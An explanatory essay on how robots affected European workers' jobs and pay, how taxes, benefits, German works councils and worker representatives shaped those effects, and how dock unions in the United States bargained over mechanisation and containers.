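None of these studies measures how the work itself changes. A worker who keeps a permanent job beside a robot may have to work faster or under closer supervision. Lewandowski and Szymczak cite research by José-Ignacio Antón and co-authors, who found that automation increased work intensity, stress and anxiety in Europe. A union could count a permanent contract as a success even if its members found the job worse than before.

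The comparisons also do not fully separate the effects of unions from those of pay levels. Unions are weakest in much of Central and Eastern Europe, where labour is also cheapest, and a firm saves far less by replacing a worker with a robot in Lithuania than in Sweden.

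## Do robots affect workers differently where labour is cheap or benefits are generous?

An industrial robot costs about the same in Poland as in Germany, but labour is cheaper in Poland. Robots did affect European workers differently where labour was cheaper, although the effects did not change steadily as labour costs rose. Benefits matter later, once a worker has lost pay or a job. In several countries, they offset most of the rise in inequality that robots would otherwise have caused.

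### Losing a job and finding one

Most studies of robots count how many people have jobs, but that total doesn't show how many workers lose jobs or are hired. In a town with 1,000 jobs, employment is stable if 20 workers lose their jobs each year and employers hire 20 unemployed people. It is also stable if 200 lose their jobs and employers hire 200, but each worker is then ten times as likely to lose a job.

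In *The impact of Robots on Labour market transitions in Europe*, Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues (2024) therefore studied these flows in 16 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used the EU's labour force survey, which records whether people are working now and whether they were a year earlier. A move from work to unemployment counts as a job separation, and a move the other way as a job finding. About 4% of workers a year went from work to unemployment. The survey does not record the last occupation of people who stopped looking for work, so the study leaves them out, including anyone who retired early because of robots. The economists used robot adoption in other western European countries as an instrumental variable.

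On average, more robots slightly reduced the risk of losing a job and did not change the chance of finding one. Earlier drafts reported a small increase in hiring, but the published article reports none. The working-paper version, Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues (2023), gives estimates for individual countries. The table shows the effect of one more robot per thousand workers, in percentage points.

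| | Labour costs in 2004 | Yearly risk of losing a job | Yearly chance of finding a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, Slovakia | lowest | a fall of less than 0.04 | about 0 |
| Slovenia | average | −0.07 | +0.42 |
| Germany | high | −0.04 | about −0.1 |

The estimated effect on finding a job is larger than the effect on losing one, but it changes the outcome for fewer people because far more people have jobs than are looking for one. In a hypothetical country with a million workers and 100,000 unemployed people, the estimates for Slovenia imply that one more robot per thousand workers would prevent 700 job losses a year and lead to 420 extra hires.

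Bachmann and colleagues also simulated employment with robot use held at its 2004 level. They estimate that the increase in robot use had added about a million jobs across the 16 countries by 2017, mainly because fewer people lost their jobs. They put the gain at about 1–2% of the working-age population in their introduction, but in their detailed results it reaches 1% only in Portugal (1.0%), the Czech Republic (1.7%) and Slovakia (2.5%). The gain was 0.1% in Germany and about zero in Poland and Sweden.

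The Slovak figure seems too large. Slovakia added 2.6 robots per thousand workers, and each reduced the yearly risk of job loss by less than 0.04 percentage points, so by 2017 the risk was at most about 0.1 points lower. Over 13 years, that would have kept less than 1.4% of workers in employment, even if none of them would have found another job. *Engines of Change* (Bělín, 2026) used social security records of Slovak employment contracts from 2004 to 2022 and found that robots had almost no effect on pay or job separations. Robots may still have helped to create jobs in Slovakia, as Bělín believes, but they do not seem to have made existing jobs much safer.

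### Why cheap labour might change the effect

Suppose a robot costs €12 an hour to run and does the work of one person. It saves a firm €18 an hour in a country where a worker costs €30, but adds €4 an hour to the firm's costs in a country where a worker costs €8. A firm in the second country will buy the robot only if it does something the worker can't, such as welding precisely enough for a foreign carmaker. A robot like that often comes with a new factory and new orders, so it may not replace anybody.

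The productivity effect works in the opposite direction, because it is larger where a robot saves the firm more money. Robots helped workers most where labour costs were average, as in Slovenia and Portugal. If the productivity effect played no part, they should have helped most in the cheapest countries. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that firms in central and eastern Europe could not find enough skilled workers to expand, though they did not test this directly. They also point out that many of the robots there went into industries that were still small. The Slovak car industry went from almost no robots in 2004 to over 280 per thousand workers in 2016, but even then it employed only 3.2% of the workforce. When Bachmann and colleagues left Slovakia out, the effects in the cheapest countries became stronger, so Slovakia partly explains the weak result there.

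Labour costs are also a poor measure of wage-setting. A German worker costs more than a Polish one partly because of collective agreements and social contributions, but also because German workers produce more per hour. Suppose the German costs €32 an hour and makes 32 parts, and the Pole costs €8 and makes 8. Labour costs €1 per part in both countries, so a robot that makes parts for 90 cents would save 10 cents per part in either one. When Bachmann and colleagues replaced labour costs with GDP per person, they got similar results. Their study therefore shows that the effects of robots varied with a country's level of development. It does not show what would happen if a union or government raised wages while productivity stayed the same.

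The working paper also compares countries with strict and lax dismissal laws. At average labour costs, robots reduced job losses about twice as much where the laws were strict, and raised hiring slightly less. This would make sense, because strict laws discourage firms from both dismissing and hiring. (The paper's introduction reports the opposite for job losses, which contradicts the detailed results.) But at German labour costs, the estimated effect on job losses is the same under strict and lax laws.

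Robots also had smaller effects on job losses and hiring where collective agreements covered more workers. Bachmann and colleagues are unsure whether bargaining was the reason. The countries with low coverage include Slovakia and the Czech Republic, where robot use grew especially fast.

### Routine workers and older workers

Workers in routine jobs benefited most from robots, even though robots can most easily take over routine tasks. In countries with average labour costs, one more robot per thousand workers raised the yearly chance of finding a job by 1.8 percentage points for clerks and other routine office workers, and by 0.5 points for machine operators and assemblers. Fewer of them lost their jobs, too. In countries with high labour costs, the effects on routine workers were mostly insignificant. The likely reason for the gains in average-cost countries is again that robots in central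 and eastern Europe came with new foreign-owned plants, which needed operators and clerks.

Older workers did worse, but this result is fragile. In the 2023 version, robots made job loss less likely for most workers under 55. Among workers aged 55 to 70, robots made job loss more likely in countries with average labour costs, and made it harder to find a new job in most countries. The first draft, Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues (2022), had reported nearly the reverse. In countries with low labour costs, it found that robots reduced job losses among older workers and did not affect job losses among the young. The economists then changed how they assigned robots to workers, so that people in industries without robots no longer counted as exposed. The correction is sensible, but because it changed the sign of the result, the result needs confirmation from other data.

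### Pay in western and eastern Europe

*The effects of automation on workers' wages* (Madoń, 2024) examined pay in 20 European countries, using earnings data on about 28 million workers from 2010, 2014 and 2018. Madoń grouped each country's workers by sector (16) and type of job (four), and expressed each group's median wage as a percentage of the national median. He then tested whether this percentage rose faster in sectors that added more robots, using robot adoption in the other countries as an instrument for each country's own adoption.

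One more robot per thousand workers raised relative pay by 1.4% of the national median for routine manual workers, 1.5% for non-routine manual workers such as drivers, and 1.0% for routine office workers. It had no significant effect on non-routine cognitive workers, who already earned about one and a half times the median. The gains differed between west and east:

| Effect on relative pay, in % of the national median | Western Europe | Eastern Europe |
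|---|---|---|
| Routine manual | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| Non-routine manual | +0.9 | +2.5 |
| Routine cognitive | +0.4 | +2.1 |
| Non-routine cognitive | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| All workers | +0.7 | +2.0 |

The overall gap between east and west is statistically significant. Among the four types of job, the gap is significant only for non-routine manual workers, and it disappears with one of the alternative instruments. Madoń suggests that extra robots raised productivity more in the east because firms there had so few, about 0.7 per thousand workers against 3.4 in the west. New car plants also needed drivers and accountants, which could explain why pay rose in jobs that robots do not do.

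Some of the increase in median pay in the west may reflect changes in the workforce rather than pay rises. Each additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of routine manual workers in a sector by 0.9 percentage points there, but by almost nothing in the east. If the workers who left were the lowest paid, their departure alone would have raised the median. Parolin's pay figures for routine jobs have the same problem.

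*Automation and Income Inequality in Europe* (Doorley, Gromadzki and colleagues, 2023) found that robots reduced pay. It used the same earnings survey, but compared 30 groups of workers by age, sex and education in each of 14 countries between 2006 and 2018. When a group's exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between groups, its wages fell by about 4% relative to other groups. This effect was almost identical in eastern and western Europe. The group's employment rate also fell by about 2 percentage points, but this estimate is only marginally significant and disappears without a control for education.

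Both studies could be right about pay. If a welder leaves a car plant that paid €20 an hour for a warehouse that pays €14, Madoń no longer counts him in the car industry, while Doorley and colleagues still count him among men of his age and education. Their method therefore captures more of what happens to displaced workers, but it only compares exposed groups with others in the same country. If robots had raised everyone's pay or employment, as the job-flow results suggest for some countries, the estimates would not show it.

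### What taxes and benefits absorbed

Unemployment benefits and lower taxes can offset part of a household's lost pay. In a hypothetical couple, a welder earns €2,500 a month and their partner earns €1,500. After paying €600 in tax, they have €3,400 to spend. The welder then loses the job and receives €1,500 in unemployment benefit. The couple's tax falls to €200, which leaves them with €2,800. The welder's loss of €2,500 in pay has therefore reduced the household's income by €600, or 18%.

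Doorley and colleagues did this calculation for whole countries. They used their estimates and 2018 household survey data to work out what each group's wages and employment would have been if robot use had stayed at its 2006 level. They then recalculated each household's taxes and benefits with EUROMOD, a computer model of European tax and benefit rules. The difference between these simulated incomes and actual incomes is the estimated effect of robots.

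They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one household has everything. For Germany, robots changed the index as follows:

| Type of income | Change in the German Gini index |
|---|---|
| Each person's income before taxes and benefits | +2.5% |
| Household income before taxes and benefits | +3.7% |
| Household income after taxes and benefits | −0.1% |

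Sharing income within households made the increase larger, perhaps because people in routine jobs often live with others in routine jobs. Benefits then reduced the index by 3.9%, while taxes reduced it by only 0.2%. (The parts do not add up exactly, probably because the study measured taxes and benefits separately.)

Benefits also had a large effect in the Czech Republic (a reduction of 6.0%) and Slovakia (4.0%), but a smaller one in the rest of eastern Europe, partly because robots had widened inequality less there. When Doorley and colleagues applied Germany's estimated losses to every country, eastern benefit systems offset more than they had with their own countries' losses. The rules also changed over time. Romania, Slovakia and Belgium would have offset noticeably more under their 2006 rules, and Germany less.

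After taxes and benefits, robots' effect on the Gini index ranged from a 1.2% fall in the Czech Republic to a 1.5% rise in Slovakia. Hungary's index rose by almost 20% between 2006 and 2018, but robots caused very little of that rise.

Lower wages slightly reduced inequality in most countries because they brought workers closer to pensioners and others on fixed incomes, so these results do not mean that the state made up most of what workers lost. In Germany and Belgium, estimated wage losses exceeded 5% for some low-paid groups.

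The share of lost income that the state replaces is a better measure. Doorley and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dolls and co-authors, who simulated a 5% fall in household market income. Taxes and benefits absorbed around 60% of the loss in Belgium, Germany and Denmark, but only 20% to 30% in some eastern and southern countries. A household in one of the less generous countries could therefore bear about twice as much of the earnings lost to the same robot as a household in Germany.

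The simulation probably overstates some effects of robots and misses others. It treats the whole gap between more and less exposed groups as a loss, although some of it might be a gain for the less exposed. It leaves out profits, although American research suggests automation raises the capital income of the very rich. It also leaves out changes in people's behaviour, such as a welder's partner working more hours.

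Collective bargaining is also harder for another country to adopt than unemployment benefit. A parliament can raise benefits by law, but bargaining often depends on trust between unions and employers, which cannot be legislated. In a 2023 interview with FBK Magazine, *The spread of automation in Europe and the impact on family income*, Lewandowski said that strong unions and collective bargaining had probably helped Germany to cope with robots better than the United States. But he did not think Italy or Poland should adopt the German model for that reason alone, because labour institutions depend on a country's history, social norms and social capital. He said there was "no perfect model of collective bargaining, minimum wage, or employment protection", and that economists still knew very little about how these institutions shape the effects of automation.

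## What do works councils change when a plant installs robots?

When German plants installed their first robots, production workers were more likely to stay in their jobs if the plant had a works council. Workers in simple manual jobs also avoided the pay cuts that similar workers suffered at plants without one. Most of the evidence comes from Findeisen and colleagues, who followed individual workers before and after the robots arrived.

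### The powers of a German works council

Employees of a German plant can elect a council if at least five of them have permanent jobs, but many never do. In 2015, 41% of German workers had one. The share was 9% in plants with 5 to 50 employees and 89% in plants with more than 500.

The Works Constitution Act, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, gives councils much more power over some decisions than over others:

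| What the employer wants to do | What the council can do |
|---|---|
| Buy robots | Comment on the plans, which it must see in good time |
| Use devices that monitor workers | Withhold its agreement until a conciliation committee decides |
| Change jobs so much that workers' skills no longer suffice | Demand a say in their training, with a conciliation committee to settle disputes |
| Move a worker to a lower pay grade | Refuse consent on certain grounds, so that the employer has to go to court |
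| Dismiss a worker | Object on certain grounds, but not forbid the dismissal |
| Reorganise the plant in a way that harms many workers | Negotiate compensation, which a conciliation committee can impose |

The rights over pay grades and reorganisation apply only in companies with more than 20 employees. A conciliation committee has equal numbers from each side and an independent chair, who votes only to break a tie. The duty to consult also covers AI. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) studies how managers and councils negotiate over AI.

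The employer must consult the works council before every dismissal, and a dismissal without consultation is void. The council has a week to object, for instance because the worker could do another job in the company or could stay after some retraining. The employer can still go ahead despite an objection, so the council's power is weaker than the veto Findeisen and colleagues describe, which they say only a labour court can overrule. But if the council has objected and the worker sues, the employer normally has to keep the worker on until the court reaches a final decision. A plant that replaces a welder with a robot may therefore have to pay for both during the case.

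A works council represents everyone in the plant, including workers who don't belong to a union, but unlike a union it may not call a strike. It also cannot make agreements about pay that unions and employers normally settle in a collective agreement, unless that agreement allows it. This suggests that councils affect who keeps a job more than how much the job pays.

### Comparing similar workers

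In 2019 a German government research institute, the IAB, asked the plants in its annual survey how many robots they had used between 2014 and 2018. Findeisen and colleagues picked out the plants that started using robots in 2015 or later and linked them to their workers' social security records. They studied production workers aged 25 to 60 who had been at the plant for at least two years before the robots came, so the study leaves out anyone the plant hired to run the robots.

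They then paired each of these workers with one at a plant that had never used robots. The two were of the same sex, worked in the same broad occupation and industry, and had similar pay and experience. Their plants were of similar size, and either both had a council or neither did. The final sample has 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

The method is called a triple difference. In an invented example, these are the shares of workers who are still at their plant three years after the robots arrive:

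| | Plants with new robots | Similar plants without robots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a council | 90% | 86% | +4 points |
| Without a council | 87% | 87% | 0 |

Everyone worked at the plant at the start, so each percentage already measures a change over time. Subtracting the figures for plants without robots removes ordinary turnover. Subtracting the bottom row from the top row then removes any effect that robots have on workers both with and without a council. The remainder, here 4 points, is how much the council changes the effect of robots.

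### Who kept their jobs and pay

The actual estimate is also about 4 percentage points. On average, about 12% of production workers left their plant within three years, so the councils prevented about a third of the usual departures. In plants without a council, robots had no clear effect on whether workers stayed.

Many workers who leave a plant find another job, so the effect on overall employment was smaller. Three years after the robots arrived, workers from plants without a council were about 1 percentage point less likely to have a job anywhere, while those from plants with a council were no less likely than before. This implies that roughly three out of four workers whom the councils kept in place would otherwise have found work elsewhere. The measure is crude because it counts anyone who worked even one day in the year as employed, but the economists found a similar pattern when they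 counted days of work.

Older workers gained most from councils. Councils raised retention about equally for workers over 55 and younger workers, but they raised the chance of having any job by about 2 percentage points for the older group and hardly at all for the younger. Without a council, robots reduced older workers' chance of having a job by about 3 points. A different study of German plants may help explain this. Deng, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, found that robots displaced workers of all ages but that the new work went mostly to the young. They found no fall in employment for any age group, but much higher turnover among low-skilled workers.

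Findeisen and colleagues argue that early retirement does not explain the gains of older workers, because they count only people still in the social security records. They may therefore miss older workers whom a plant persuaded to retire.

Councils raised retention in the quarter of plants where workers were easiest to replace, but not in the rest. Plants that would struggle to hire replacements have reason to keep their workers even without a council. The economists measured how easily workers could be replaced by comparing vacancies with jobseekers, by region and detailed occupation, and weighting the result by each plant's mix of jobs. When they split the plants in half instead, the difference between the two groups was smaller.

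Councils had no measurable effect on the average pay of workers who stayed at their plant. But workers in simple manual jobs earned about 3.5% more than they would have without a council, or €105 a month for someone earning €3,000. The estimate for older workers is also positive but imprecise. Pay stayed about level in plants with a council and fell in the others, probably because a council can resist moving a worker to a lower pay grade. The study follows each worker's pay over time, so this result cannot come from badly paid colleagues leaving, as Madoń's figures on median pay might.

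Some of this protection may have come at other employees' expense. In a later article on the same research, Findeisen and colleagues report that councils also limited the earnings gains of workers outside production. These smaller gains are part of the reason earnings were less unequal than they would have been without councils.

### More training and fewer new hires

A plant that keeps its existing workers has to make them useful in new jobs, and it has less need to hire. To see whether this happened, Findeisen and colleagues looked at plants that had installed their first robots and compared those with a works council to plants of similar size in the same industry without one. The table shows the gap between the two groups.

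| Plants with a council compared with those without | 2–4 years before robots | The year before and the year of adoption | 1–2 years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers trained in a year | +4.9 points | +14.5 points | +7.0 points |
| New hires in half a year | −3.4 | −7.2 | −3.7 |
| Value added per worker | +12% | +16% | +30% |

The only statistically significant gaps are those in training and hiring around the time of adoption, and the one in value added afterwards.

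Plants with councils trained more of their workers when the robots arrived, which is when retraining is most useful. This is partly because the law lets a council demand a say in training when jobs change. Workers may also be more willing to learn skills that are useful only at their plant if they expect to stay there.

The size of the jump in the training gap is uncertain. Each of the three gaps has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. In separate estimates for simple and skilled jobs, the gap grew much less, from 12 to 15 points in simple jobs and from 8 to 13 in skilled ones. Across all the plants, an average of 29% of workers were in training before adoption and 30% during it, so plants without councils may have cut training while the others increased it.

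Around the time they adopted robots, plants with a works council made about seven fewer hires in half a year than plants without one. The average plant made 14. Plants with councils did not employ measurably fewer people in total, so the councils mostly changed who had the jobs, favouring existing workers at the expense of new ones. The study did not follow the people these plants would otherwise have hired. Those people may have lost little in regions with plenty of vacancies, but the councils had their effect where jobseekers most outnumbered vacancies.

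### Did councils screen out weak investments?

Findeisen and colleagues argue that councils may also lead plants to avoid so-so technologies. Suppose a plant is considering two robots, each displacing two workers. After paying for the machine, the plant would save €30,000 with the first and €100,000 with the second, so it would buy both if it had no council. With a council, it expects to spend €50,000 per robot on retraining or compensating the workers, so it buys only the second.

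If the displaced workers would have lost €50,000 in pay, the council has prevented an investment that would have left the plant and its workers a combined €20,000 worse off. The average robot in the plant now saves €100,000 before retraining costs, compared with €65,000 without a council, because the plant did not install the robot that would have saved less.

If this is right, plants with councils should buy fewer robots, or better ones. The evidence that they buy fewer is weak. Among plants that did not use robots in 2014, about 1.6% adopted them by 2018. The estimated adoption rate is 0.4 percentage points lower for plants with a council than for similar plants without one, with a margin of error from 1.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher. The abstract says that "works councils do not hinder robot adoption", but these figures are also compatible with councils preventing most of it. Among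 plants that adopted robots, those with councils had about as many per worker as those without.

The evidence is somewhat better that adopters with a council bought different robots. The share of their robots that worked behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher, and such robots are usually large and productive. The share that cost less than €50,000 was 9 points lower, but this difference is not statistically significant. I would not treat a fence as a good measure of quality, though, because German councils have a say in accident prevention and some may simply have insisted on fences. A fenced robot could well displace more people than a small one that works alongside them.

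The productivity figures fit the argument better. Among plants that adopted robots, those with a council produced about 12% more per worker than those without one before adoption, and 30% more afterwards. But average value added per worker across all the adopters fell slightly after adoption, so the gap may have widened partly because plants without a council did worse. These comparisons between plants, which Findeisen and colleagues call descriptive, are much less certain than the results for individual workers.

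### Did the councils cause the difference?

Workers have to organise an election to get a council, so plants with one are not a random sample. They tend to be larger and more productive, and to pay better. A company that plans for the long term might be on good terms with its council and also retrain and keep its staff, but it might have retrained and kept them even without a council.

The study accounts for some of these differences. It pairs workers only within plants of similar size and the same council status, so it never directly compares a large plant that has a council with a small workshop that doesn't. Workers' careers at the two kinds of plant were also moving in parallel before the robots came. The results were similar when the economists allowed for different trends at large and small plants. When they allowed for other investment in the same year, in buildings or computers, the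 effect on retention appeared later and was larger, but the estimate was less precise.

None of this measures the quality of management. The method also assumes that the other changes that come with installing robots are similar in plants with and without a council. If plants with councils bought robots to expand and the others bought them to cut costs, the method would attribute the resulting difference to the councils.

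The small number of plants is a further weakness. The survey found only 215 that adopted robots for the first time, and 43% of them had a council, so the estimates compare at most about 90 adopters with a council and 120 without. When one plant closes a production line, dozens of people may leave at once, but the study calculates its margins of error from pairs of workers rather than whole plants. This probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

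The study also follows workers for only three years. Councils may have delayed some departures without preventing them, although Dauth and colleagues found that robots made German workers more likely to be at the same plant even after 20 years, especially in unionised regions. Unemployment in Germany was also falling between 2015 and 2018. The councils' effect might be larger in a recession, since they mattered most where workers were easy to replace, unless plants were in such trouble that they had to dismiss people anyway.

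Despite these doubts, the case that works councils protect existing workers is fairly good. The effect appears in dismissals and pay grades, where the law gives councils power, but not in average pay, where they have little. It is less obvious that good management alone would produce this pattern.

### Employee representatives and robots in other countries

Across Europe, workplaces with employee representatives are slightly more likely to use robots than similar workplaces without them. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces with at least ten employees. About a quarter had a union, a works council or a similar official body, and 7% used robots. Within the same country and industry, workplaces with representatives were 7 percentage points more likely to use robots. The gap fell to 1.4 points when the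 economists controlled for size and other characteristics, because large workplaces tend to have both representatives and robots. With the same controls, the gap for digital tools that analyse data was 3.8 points.

This is hard to reconcile with the old hold-up argument in economics. Once a firm has paid for an expensive machine, its workers can demand a share of the profit, and a firm that foresees this may not buy the machine. But worker representatives might encourage automation by making workers more expensive and harder to dismiss, or by helping to reorganise work and retrain staff, which makes the machines more useful.

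Belloc and colleagues favour the explanation about reorganisation and training. They asked whether robots were more common where managers said representatives had more influence. The table shows the difference in robot use, in percentage points, relative to workplaces with no representatives.

| Representatives' influence | On training | On working time | On dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decisions to influence | −0.9 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
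| Little or none | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| Moderate or great | +2.9 | +3.9 | +2.8 |

Robots were clearly more common where representatives had a real say in training and working time. But they were also more common where representatives had a say in dismissals, so the table does not separate the two explanations as well as the economists suggest. Other results count against the idea that representatives drive firms to automate by raising wages. Representation was linked to robot use only where unions and employers mostly set pay above the workplace level, which leaves local representatives little influence over wages. Recent strikes also made no difference.

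The pattern varies. A 2019 study by Genz and co-authors, cited by Belloc and colleagues, found that German plants with works councils used less digital technology, except where many jobs were physically demanding. More technology is also not always good for workers. Burdin, Dughera and colleagues (2023) found in *Contested Transparency* that European workplaces with employee representatives are also more likely to monitor staff digitally.

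To better isolate the effect of worker representation, Belloc and colleagues used an Italian law that lets workers set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. They compared about 2,400 firms within five employees of the limit. Firms above it were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have such a body. They were no more likely to have bought robots, though few firms of that size buy any. But they were 5.7 points more likely to have invested in advanced digital tools, and the share of workers they trained was 3.5 points higher. Hiring and departures did not differ between the two groups.

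The effect on digital tools seems too large to come from representative bodies alone. Crossing the limit gives only 9.3% of firms such a body and makes 5.7% of firms invest. If the bodies explained all of that investment, having one would have to raise a firm's chance of investing by about 61 percentage points. Other rules change at the same limit, including protection against unfair dismissal and access to a scheme that tops up wages when a firm cuts hours. The economists tried to allow for these rules, but the rules probably still explain part of the jump.

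## What have unions won by bargaining over new technology directly?

Unions can strike over a new machine or ask for higher pay in return for accepting one. A German works council may do neither, though it can object to a dismissal or demand retraining. A few unions have used these powers, and they have mostly won money and job security for existing members in return for letting employers automate. Workers outside the union, and those who joined the trade later, got much less. Agreements on generative AI provide for notice, consent and consultation more often than money, and their effect on jobs and pay is still unknown.

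| | What employers gained | What existing members gained | Who gained little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific docks, 1960 | Freedom to mechanise and use smaller gangs | Guaranteed hours and retirement money | "B" men and casual workers |
| Atlantic and Gulf docks, from the 1960s | Container shipping | A guaranteed annual income | Casual workers and dockers in small ports |
| New York newspaper printers, 1974 | Computer typesetting | Jobs for life | Future printers |
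| Hollywood writers, 2023 and 2026 | Use of AI within limits | Protection of credit and fees | Writers whom studios no longer hire |

### The Pacific docks agreement of 1960

In the 1950s dockers still loaded most cargo piece by piece, in crates, bales and barrels. On the American Pacific coast, their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), had won rules that limited how fast the work could go. According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), the union gave these rules up because trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo away from ships and its leaders thought new methods were inevitable. They also feared that the government might impose worse terms if they resisted. In 1957 they decided to let employers pay to have the rules removed.

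The two sides signed the deal on 18 October 1960. The text, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), gave employers the right to change methods and use labour-saving machines. It changed three rules in particular:

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one load | At most 2,100 pounds | No fixed limit where the cargo or the method had changed |
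| Cargo on pallets | Dockers could insist on unpacking and repacking it on the dock | It could go straight to or from the ship |
| Men in the hold | Eight | At least four, with two to four more for cargo moved by hand |

Employers no longer had to hire "unnecessary men". If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the dockers had to keep working with the employer's number until an arbitrator decided. They could still object to work that was unsafe or too heavy for one person.

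In return, employers paid $29 million into a fund, made up of $1.5 million they had already contributed and $5 million a year for five and a half years. The annual payment was about 5% of what employers spent on dock labour in 1960. According to Keesling, $3 million a year was for early retirement, death benefits and similar payments, and $2 million was to guarantee registered dockers at least 35 hours' pay a week.

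The guarantee covered only hours lost to mechanization. If a new crane cut a docker's week to 30 hours, the fund would pay him for the other five, but it would pay nothing if a recession caused the same cut. The employers' costs were also capped, because benefits would shrink if the fund ran short. Each day of an illegal strike could cost the fund up to $13,650. The union and the employers could also jointly force older men to retire early, which would leave more work for the rest.

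Only men who were already fully registered could benefit. When one of them retired or left, nobody inherited his guarantee.

### Why the guarantee never paid out

The fund never had to pay for lost hours, because there was plenty of work while the guarantee lasted. Keesling's figures show what happened on the Pacific docks (bulk cargo counts at a fifth of its weight):

| | 1960 | 1966 | 1970 | 1977 |
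|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo, million tons | 19.9 | 31.2 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Hours worked, millions | 23.8 | 26.7 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 4.70 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

Output per hour rose by 40% between 1960 and 1966, but the amount of cargo rose by 57%, so dockers worked more hours in total. By 1966 the guarantee money had built up a surplus of $13 million. The 8,726 men who had been fully registered in 1960 and were still working received $1,223 each.

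In these first six years, dockers shared fully in the gains. Labour cost per hour rose by 43%, slightly more than output per hour, so employers' labour cost per ton of cargo stayed about the same. One estimate that Keesling cites nevertheless puts the employers' net gain by 1966 at $120 million, four times what they had promised the fund. Employers could still have gained because wages would probably have risen under the old rules too, and faster loading meant that expensive ships spent less time in port.

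Much of the early gain came from dropping the old rules rather than from new machines. Once the union had given up the rules that limited the workload, machines were the best way left to make the work lighter. In 1963, according to Air Freight News, the union complained that employers were making dockers work harder without mechanising, and demanded forklifts and other equipment. The employers resisted.

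The second agreement, in 1966, brought the largest pay rise in the union's history and $34.5 million for the fund over five years. Men aged 62 or over with 25 years' service could retire with $13,000, up from $7,920. They lost $83.33 of it for each month they stayed on. But the agreement dropped the guarantee of hours.

The union had given up the guarantee just before containers arrived in large numbers and its members needed it. Between 1966 and 1970, cargo rose by another 27%, but hours fell by 26%. Output per hour rose by 71% and labour cost per hour by only 18%, about as much as consumer prices, so this time employers kept nearly all of the gain.

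Growing trade protected dockers' hours between 1960 and 1966, as the growth of weaving had once protected British spinners, so this history does not show how dockers would have fared without the agreement. The agreement's contribution is easier to see in the retirement payments and the shared surplus.

### "B" men, casual workers and the strike of 1971

On the Pacific docks, fully registered "A" men belonged to the union and had first call on work. "B" men took what was left, and casual workers came last. The 1960 agreement gave B men and casual workers no guarantee, retirement payment or share of the surplus, and neither group had a vote on it.

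B men also did the hardest work. According to *B Men and Automation*, an article on the San Francisco history website FoundSF, most of the older A men worked on deck or on the dock, while B men and casual workers were in the hold, where the pace had risen most. The article is hostile to the union's leaders and gives no figures on workloads. B men probably gained some work in the busy years up to 1966, but they had no protection when hours fell.

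By then many A men were unhappy too, and 42% of them voted against the agreement of 1966. When it expired in 1971, they voted to strike by 9,317 to 343, according to Imbagliazzo's *The 71' ILWU Strike Vote!*, a history on the website of the union's Seattle branch. The strike lasted 134 days, with a break when President Nixon obtained a court order.

Wages were only one of the issues. Employers had begun moving the packing and unpacking of containers away from the docks, to workers whom FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* describes as more docile. They also wanted to employ crane drivers and other skilled men permanently, instead of through the union's hiring hall, which had traditionally shared out the work. The union wanted a guarantee of work again, without a ceiling on what employers would pay.

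The 1972 settlement guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours a week. To finance this, employers paid $1 for every ton of cargo that other workers packed into containers near a port. Pay and benefits were to rise by 34.3% in 17 months, but a federal board cut the first year's increase from 20.9% to 14.9%. Johnston, writing in the *Journal of Labor and Society*, considers the strike a painful defeat that did little to settle who controlled the pace of mechanisation.

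The union did better on pay than that suggests. Labour cost per hour more than doubled between 1970 and 1977, while consumer prices rose by 56%. But hours worked fell by another 39%, and the ports needed far fewer dockers.

### Resistance on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts

Another union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), represented dockers from Maine to Texas and fought automation much harder. Levinson (2012) contrasts the two unions in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*. In 1964 the ILA refused to consider any cut in jobs without a guaranteed annual wage. It eventually won a guaranteed income for members who lost hours to containers, partly funded by a charge on each container. In 2005 the charge was still financing payments to New York dockers. The contents of the port's contract for 2004 to 2010, USMX's *NYSA ILA NY Agreement 2004 2010*, also list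 a fund for the guaranteed income.

Some small ports on the coast did not earn enough to pay for a guarantee, so the union tried to protect gang sizes there instead. New York's port regulator had already halved the number of registered dockers between 1953 and 1964, mostly by removing casual workers, so the guarantee covered a much smaller group.

The unions started from opposite positions but won similar terms. By 1972 both had an income guarantee for established members and a charge on containers. The main difference was that the Pacific union had let its first guarantee lapse, while the New York payments continued for decades. Resistance may therefore have been the better strategy for a docker who was 40 when containers arrived.

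Whether it was worse for the ports is less certain. Levinson credits the 1960 agreement with turning Los Angeles and Long Beach into the country's largest container ports, but the growth of trade with Asia would have favoured them under any contract. Investment figures weakly support Levinson's view. The Pacific ports made 71% of their 1946–1972 investment after 1960, compared with 61% for all American ports. But the North Atlantic ports spent more in total in the last seven of those years, so the ILA's resistance did not keep investment away.

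The two unions still differ over automation. The ILA's 2024 contract bans fully automated terminals until 2030, according to AI Job Watch, a website that follows union bargaining. The ban keeps people at the controls while it lasts, but it does not give them a share of any savings, and the union will have to win it again when the machines are better.

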